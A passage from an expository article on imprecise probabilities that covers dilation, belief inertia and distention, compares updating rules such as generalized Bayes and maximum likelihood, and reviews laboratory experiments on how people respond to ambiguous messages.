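| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

The agent needs a probability above 1/3 to act. Two checked messages are enough for it to act on good news, although the message still dilates H. After three, the message no longer dilates H, and bad news rightly stops the agent, because acting is then worse than not acting under every measure.

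Even if the first coding is correct, there is only a 73% chance that the first three messages all fit it, and each misfit cancels one fit, so the agent may need more messages. A more open-minded agent doesn't need many more checks. If its lowest prior for the first coding is one in a million, six fitting messages will let it act on good news.

### Belief inertia

If the prior for the coding ranges from 0 to 1, further evidence never narrows the range, for the same reason that no number of tests could narrow the mechanic's range when it started at 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Here it also keeps further evidence from ending the agent's paralysis, because every later message from the source will dilate H as much as the first one did.

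Removing the two endpoints doesn't help. After three fitting messages, a measure that began with a probability of about 1 in 73,000 for the first coding gives it 1%, and the set contains even smaller priors. Fitting messages raise this probability under every remaining measure, but there is no limit on how slowly it can rise.

A theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, which Stewart and Nielsen discuss, explains the difference. The measures in a set will almost surely come to agree in the long run if they assign probability zero to the same events and the set consists of finitely many measures and their mixtures. The range from 0.01 to 0.99 meets both conditions. The range from 0 to 1 fails the first, and the same range without its endpoints fails the second.

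In *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, Bradley describes another way that evidence can fail to end the paralysis. A set of measures representing complete ignorance includes "anti-inductive" ones, which give heads an even chance on each of two tosses but make a second head very unlikely after a first. Under such a measure, a run of accurate messages is a reason to expect the next one to be wrong. He also shows that the set of all beta distributions, a standard family of priors for a coin's bias, still spans the full range of probabilities between 0 and 1 after any number of tosses.

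Walley accepted inertia as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, but Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats it as a serious problem for the view that a credal set should contain every measure compatible with the evidence. An agent that follows this view has trouble justifying a lower limit of 0.01, because it must also include 0.001 if its evidence doesn't rule that out. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it thought of a possibility before or after getting the relevant evidence, which he finds hard to accept.

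One way to end the paralysis is to change the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that an agent without prior information cannot learn with either generalized Bayes' rule or the geometric rule, however strong the data are. The agent can learn with relative maximum likelihood, which moves the whole set towards the measures that gave the message the highest probability. With α at 0.4, one fitting message narrows the probability of the first coding from 0–1 to 0.86–1, which is a lot to conclude from one message.

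Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps generalized Bayes' rule and limits how stubborn the priors can be. Each prior carries the weight of s imaginary observations, so after k fits in n checked messages the probability that the next message fits lies between

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any checks and 1/2 to 1 after two checks that fit, and the agent will then act on good news about H. So it can begin with no idea whether the source is reliable and still learn, provided it has a value for s, which sets how fast it learns. The evidence doesn't determine s, and a larger s makes the agent learn more slowly.

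### When more data widen the range

Even a set of probabilities that evidence can narrow may dilate more as data accumulate, if the question also becomes more precise. *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities and the Asymptotics of Robust Bayesian Inference* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1994) examines this for confidence intervals, following earlier work by Pericchi and Walley.

Suppose an agent estimates a quantity from n measurements whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its interval is the average measurement plus or minus 1.96/√n. Before the agent sees the data, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, whatever the prior. Now let the credal set be a contamination neighbourhood, with 90% of the prior spread as a standard normal distribution and the other 10% placed anywhere. If the measurements average about zero, the lower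 probability that the interval contains the true value becomes roughly

(0.9 × 0.95/√n) / (0.9/√n + 0.1 × 0.147)

The worst measure puts its free 10% just outside the interval, where the data are 0.147 times as likely as at the centre. As the interval shrinks, the normal part of the prior has less and less probability near the average, but the 10% lump stays the same size.

| Measurements | Probability that the interval contains the true value |
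|---|---|
| None yet | exactly 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 to above 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 to above 0.99 |

An agent that uses the unanimity rule would accept an even bet on the interval before the experiment and refuse it after 10,000 measurements. Herron and colleagues found that the dilation disappears in the long run if the interval's length shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), which is slower than 1/√n. With 10,000 measurements, widening the interval from ±0.020 to ±0.043 raises the lower probability above 0.99. In this model, more data also settle a fixed question, such as whether the quantity is positive, unless the true value is exactly zero. The agent should therefore be wary of someone who keeps redefining the bet as the data come in.

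### Distention

A set can spread out as a whole without dilating any event. Stewart and Nielsen measure its spread by the largest total variation distance between any two of its measures. An observation distends the set if this distance grows whatever the result. White's coin puzzle showed that dilation can occur without distention, because the distance there stays the same. For the reverse, Stewart and Nielsen give an example with two measures and four states:

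| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The measures start 0.10 apart. Learning that the state is 1 or 2 increases the distance to 0.17, and learning that it is 3 or 4 increases it to 0.11. Yet no observation dilates any event in this model. For example, the event "state 2 or 3" has a probability of 0.3 under both measures. Its probability becomes 0.50–0.67 after the first result and 0.14–0.25 after the second. Both ranges are wider than before, but the first is entirely above 0.3 and the second entirely below it, so the measures agree on whether each result makes the event more or less likely.

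Distention can happen without dilation because the distance between the measures isn't tied to a particular event. The measures may disagree most about one event after one result and about a different event after the other.

Dilation is a more direct threat than distention to an agent that follows the unanimity rule and faces one bet. The agent's choice depends on the lowest expected utility of acting, and the spread of the whole set only limits how far that can fall. If no two measures are more than d apart, the expected utility of the running example's bet can't vary by more than 3d. Distention raises this limit, but the agent may not reach it. Distention matters more when many decisions depend on the same beliefs, or when a group must agree on a range of questions before adopting a policy. Stewart and Nielsen point out that, for some groups, a "devious experimenter" could design an experiment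 that takes them further from consensus whatever the result.

### Beliefs about the measures

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) proposes a solution to both dilation and inertia. The agent has a credal set, a second set of probability distributions over the members of the first, a third set over the members of the second, and so on. New evidence shifts weight in the higher-order distributions towards the measures that gave it the highest probability.

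One example is an urn of 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The agent draws a red ball and puts it back. With an ordinary credal set, the agent learns only that the urn contains at least one red ball. But if it started with a distribution that treats every composition as equally likely, seeing the red ball raises its probability of red on the next draw from 1/3 to just over 1/2.

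Dilation is harder to remove. In a second-order version of the matching coins, seeing the first coin still spreads the second-order probabilities of a match from 0 to 1. The improvement is that only one second-order distribution gives each extreme value, while infinitely many give each value in between. That doesn't help an agent that refuses to act whenever even one distribution counts against acting.

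Hibshman and Weninger conjecture that, as the order increases, almost all the distributions come to agree with a uniform distribution over the original set. They haven't proved this, nor have they proved the assumption that a uniform distribution exists at every order, which the conjecture needs. They support the conjecture with finite-sample computer simulations up to the fourth order.

If Hibshman and Weninger are right, an agent that follows the near-unanimous view would treat the lamp's two codings as equally likely, keep H at 1/2, act, and learn from checked messages. But it would then behave like an agent with one prior, and they acknowledge that for statistical testing their method is equivalent to using a particular prior. That prior depends on how one measures the distance between distributions, and they accept that it may not suit real people, who bring other information to a problem.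 The model may be a good argument for that prior, but an agent that adopts the prior has largely given up the imprecision that made dilation possible. If the agent keeps the unanimity rule instead, a few distributions that disagree with the rest can still stop it from acting.

### A sender that keeps changing the code

The agent in the learning example recovered because the coding stayed the same. A sender can prevent this recovery by using a new coding for each message, and can then also use weaker messages. A red and a blue flash from a lamp that is 60% accurate cancel out if they share a coding. If each flash has its own unknown coding, any two flashes widen the probability of H from 1/2 to 0.31–0.69, which stops the agent in the running example every time.

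The sender has a harder task if the agent soon learns the key to each message. To stop an agent that starts with H at 1/2, the first message must be at least 67% accurate. If the key then shows that a 67% accurate message favoured H, H becomes 67% likely, and the next message must be 80% accurate. If that one also turns out to favour H, the third must be 94% accurate, and the fourth 99.6%. Each message gives the agent evidence once it has the key, so a sender that wants to hide the truth about H gradually reveals it. If the agent learns the key to a perfectly accurate lamp, it knows whether H is true, and no later message can dilate H under generalized Bayes' rule.

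But the sender may only need to delay the agent. If the bet expires before the key arrives, the agent recovers too late to take it. The theorems about long-run agreement don't limit how long agreement can take, and they don't guarantee agreement about H if the messages never reveal enough to settle whether H is true.

An agent that can't learn the codes can still learn how often H is true when it receives a message it can't read. Suppose it has received 100 such messages about similar bets, each in a new code, and later found that H was true in 50 cases. The next time such a message arrives, Walley's formula with s = 2 gives H a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent acts. To do this, the agent must record outcomes even for the bets it declined, and it must have reason to think that the new case resembles the old ones. The sender could respond by sending unreadable messages mainly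 when H is false. The agent would then learn from its record to treat them as evidence against H, and the sender would be back to ordinary persuasion, which can stop this agent at most three quarters of the time.

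## Experiments on people and tests on machine systems

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether dilation changes people's choices. The results bear on the theory of ambiguous persuasion, which assumes that receivers update by generalized Bayes' rule and are therefore swayed by hidden codes.

### A report that may be true or reversed

Shishkin and Ortoleva ran a direct test at Princeton in February 2019. Participants picked a colour and won $20 if a ball of that colour came out of an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. To show how much the bet was worth to them, they marked the smallest amount they would rather have than the bet on a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20.

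In another question with the same kind of urn, the computer drew the ball and reported its colour before participants valued the bet. A chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of chips determined whether the report was true or reversed. Participants had to click on the reported colour to show that they had seen it, and could then bet on either colour.

To measure attitudes to ambiguity, Shishkin and Ortoleva asked participants how much they valued a bet on an urn whose mix of colours was unknown. People who valued it less than the 50/50 bet were classed as ambiguity-averse, and people who valued it more as ambiguity-seeking. Two of the 91 participants gave answers that were inconsistent with any attitude to risk, which left 89.

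The theory makes a fairly exact prediction. If the report is true with probability q, the ball has the reported colour with probability q. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person is as unsure about the bag of chips as about the urn with the unknown mix. After either report, the 50/50 bet should be worth no more to that person than the bet on the unknown urn. For the median ambiguity-averse participant, this would be a fall of $2.50. The actual changes were much smaller:

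| Attitude to ambiguity | People | Value fell | No change | Value rose | Median change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% | $0 | −$0.56 |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% | $0 | +$0.60 |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% | +$1.00 | +$2.20 |

Most ambiguity-averse people didn't behave as generalized Bayes' rule and maximin predict. The more averse among them didn't react more strongly either, once Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two participants who had valued an even chance of $20 at $18.50. The order of the questions made some difference, but even among ambiguity-averse people who saw the 50/50 urn first, only 39% lowered their value. The ambiguity-seeking group did follow the theory, which predicts that a wider range makes a bet more attractive to them. Shishkin and Ortoleva report the same main findings in the version they published in 2023.

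Participants could also accept a smaller prize to see or avoid the report. An ambiguity-averse person who expects to dilate should pay to avoid it, but only 37% of that group would. About half put no value on it either way, and 11% would have paid to see it.

Inattention doesn't explain this well, because the ambiguity-seeking participants reacted to the same reports. Some participants might have picked their colour by a mental coin toss, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix of chips. But a coin toss would work equally well on the unknown urn, and the ambiguity-averse group still valued that bet less.

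Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may ignore messages that could only make them worse off, or may use a different updating rule. One candidate, Hanany and Klibanoff's method of updating to fit a plan, predicts no change for ambiguity-averse people and a rise for ambiguity-seeking ones, as in the table. However, Shishkin and Ortoleva also cite two direct tests, by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) and by Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), which found more support for consequentialism (judging by what could still happen) than for dynamic consistency (keeping to one's plans).

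The experiment is equally strong evidence against maximum-likelihood updating. That rule discards no probability distributions here, just as it discards none in the secret lamp example with a prior of 1/2, so it predicts the same fall. An urn with 60 balls of one colour would distinguish the two rules, because only maximum-likelihood updating predicts that people would become more confident of the majority colour after either report.

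### A true fact that people prefer not to know

Dilation has more effect when the message is plainly true. *A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) used an urn of 21 balls. Five are green and numbered 1, and five are blue and numbered 2. The other eleven are either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportion. One bet pays €10 if the number is 3 or 4 and €4 otherwise. Another pays €4 if the number is 3 or 4 and €10 otherwise.

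The first bet wins with a probability of exactly 11/21 (about 0.52). If someone learns that the ball is green, its number must be 1 or 3. The urn may hold from zero to eleven green 3s, so the probability of winning now lies between 0 and 11/16 (about 0.69). The range is the same if the ball is blue. Learning the colour therefore dilates the bet in the strict sense, even when there is no doubt that the message is true.

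Participants first chose between the two bets without knowing the ball's colour. They then faced the same choice for a second, identical urn, after learning the colour of its ball and with every prize €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two selected bets to keep, and 62% preferred the lower-paying one, which they knew less about.

A maximin agent would do the same. The first bet is worth €7.14 on average if the agent doesn't know the colour. If it does, the most it can guarantee on average is €6.38, by betting on the 1 or the 2. An agent with a single measure that maximizes expected winnings would do the opposite. Whatever number of green 3s it expects, one of the two bets has at least an even chance of winning once it knows the colour, so that bet is worth at least €7.50.

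Participants who avoided the information were also more likely to be ambiguity-averse. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, add that neither a dislike of complexity nor messages of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the result. This fits what happened at Princeton. People may find it easier to dismiss a report that might be reversed than a fact they know is true. If so, a sender who wants to stop people from acting should use a true fact whose bearing on the bet is unclear, rather than a secret code.

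Another test with true information found no such effect. In *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, Wada and Kato (2024) asked 66 Japanese students to value a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of blue and white balls. The students then imagined that someone had drawn a ball of one colour and put it back, and valued a bet on the next draw. Using a contamination model, Wada and Kato predicted that ambiguity-averse students would value the second bet less. The relation they found between ambiguity attitude and the change in value was the opposite of the one they predicted.

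This is weak evidence against dilation, because the first ball is a clue to what the urn contains, so someone who imagines a blue ball has reason to expect more blue. Of the thirty students who gave the same value after either colour, 60% fitted the prediction, compared with 25% of the rest. The method also tends to produce the reversed relation by accident. A student who carelessly gives the unknown urn too low a value will look ambiguity-averse, and their next answer will look like a rise.

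Wada and Kato repeated the test with a real urn and two real draws. Ambiguity-averse students again tended to raise their values, though more participants felt confused after the second draw than after the first. Wada and Kato take the confusion as a possible indirect sign of dilation, but it could equally come from the task being longer and more complicated.

### Guessing a number from an ambiguous message

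In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) asked 119 students in Mannheim and Düsseldorf to guess a number that a computer had drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and paid them more for closer guesses. One message meant that the number was below 50. The other two both meant that it was above 50, but the colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which of them meant between 50 and a known threshold c, and which meant between c and 100. Some students knew that the urn held equal numbers of red and blue balls, and others knew nothing about the mix.

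A student who treats the two codings as equally likely should guess 75 after either of the last two messages. A maximin student who updates by generalized Bayes' rule should instead choose the number with the same expected error under both codings:

| Threshold c | Guess with equally likely codings | Maximin guess |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 75 | 66.1 |
| 64 | 75 | 70.0 |
| 86 | 75 | 80.0 |
| 96 | 75 | 83.9 |

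With c at 86, for example, a guess of 80 misses by 13 on average whether the number is above or below the threshold. A guess of 75 would miss by 18 on average if the number is above it. But a student who guesses 75 after both messages misses by 12.5 on average under either coding, so hedging after the message is slightly worse than the best plan made beforehand.

Kellner and colleagues focused on the 48% of students who had shown they could update correctly when nothing was ambiguous. They also measured anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any number on the screen, with tasks in which c carried no information. Among these students, those who were ambiguity-averse and didn't know the urn's mix raised their guess by 0.126 points for each extra point on the threshold, after allowing for anchoring. Moving the threshold from 54 to 96 would therefore raise the guess by about 5 points, compared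 with almost 18 for full maximin. They describe the anchoring effect as similar in size, which suggests that roughly half the total effect came from the wish to reduce ambiguity.

Ambiguity-neutral students showed no significant effect beyond anchoring, as the theory predicts. The comparison between urns is less convincing. For ambiguity-averse students who knew that the urn was evenly mixed, the estimate was 0.096 (standard error 0.078), which is not significantly different from zero but also not clearly different from the other urn's estimate of 0.126 (standard error 0.061). Some of the hedging may therefore be a response to a complicated lottery, not to unknown odds.

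Kellner and colleagues suggest that their results can be reconciled with Shishkin and Ortoleva's if people ignore an ambiguous message only when it has no value to begin with. In Kellner and colleagues' experiment, the messages always revealed whether the number was above 50, so students had a reason to pay attention. If this is right, a sender can get people to pay attention to a secret code by combining it with something useful.

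### Do people drop measures?

Evidence from other tasks favours updating rules that drop some probability measures. When people take turns predicting the value of a good, they use their own signal roughly as Bayes' rule requires if it agrees with what they inferred from the person before them, but give it too much weight if it disagrees. A generalized form of maximum likelihood updating can explain this pattern. A conflicting signal is evidence against the measures under which the earlier person reasoned well, and someone who drops those measures will rely more on their own signal. Generalized Bayes' rule keeps those measures and doesn't fit the pattern.

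In one set of learning tasks, about 60% of participants behaved like ordinary Bayesians with a single probability measure, whether or not they knew the odds behind the urn. In another set, people gave new signals too much weight when they didn't know the odds.

Two further results are hard to reconcile with maximin. In *Experimental evidence on valuation and learning with multiple priors*, Qiu and Weitzel (2013) asked people for their single best estimate of a probability, the other probabilities they considered possible and their confidence in each. The single estimate resembled a confidence-weighted average of the others and best predicted how much people would pay for an ambiguous asset. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) varied people's confidence over several priors by changing how long they could look at a black-and-white grid. More time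 made people more confident, and they then gave more weight to their priors and less to new signals.

Unclear reliability also affects how people update when a message clearly points one way. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that Epstein and Halevy found larger departures from Bayes' rule when signals were ambiguous, and that Liang (2019) found that people underreact to uncertain information, especially good news. This underreaction could help an adversary even without dilation, because someone who discounts doubtful good news more than doubtful bad news will tend to become too cautious.

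Ordinary words make it difficult to hide which answer a message supports. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after a recommendation from an AI assistant. About half of them knew nothing about the assistant's accuracy. In 98% of 60,252 cases, people either moved their estimate towards the recommendation or didn't change it. They moved it most when the recommendation contradicted a confident opinion. Participants gave a single probability each time, so the experiment can't show whether their ranges of probabilities widened, but they clearly didn't treat "over 21" as equally likely to mean the reverse.

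### Machine systems and the unanimity rule

None of these experiments tested a machine system, so they leave open whether any learned model shows dilation in the strict sense. To find dilation, a tester would have to keep the question the same and show that the model's probability range widens around its old range whichever message it receives. Making a model uncertain and counting how often it declines to answer would not be enough, because a model with a single probability distribution will also decline if a blurred image lowers its confidence below a fixed limit. The tester would also have to rule out plain error, because a poorly trained model might become less confident after any unfamiliar input.

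The experiments on people can't show whether an agent built to use generalized Bayes' rule and the unanimity rule would stop, because that follows from the agent's credal set, the message and the bet. Participants also had no status quo to fall back on when they gave prices, made guesses or chose between bets, so the experiments tested maximin and not Bewley's inertia.

The experiments on people offer some guidance on how wide a realistic set of probabilities might be. The median ambiguity-averse participant at Princeton marked down a bet paying $20 by $2.50. If that participant was neutral towards risk, this means treating an unknown chance of winning as 0.375 instead of 0.5. An agent with a lower probability of 0.375 after a coded message would still take the running example's bet, which requires more than 1/3, but would refuse the bet that gains 4 or loses 3, which requires more than 0.43.

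An agent trained to imitate people's decisions might behave differently from one built on either rule. If it copied the majority in these experiments, it would disregard a report that might be reversed but give up money to avoid learning a fact it couldn't interpret.
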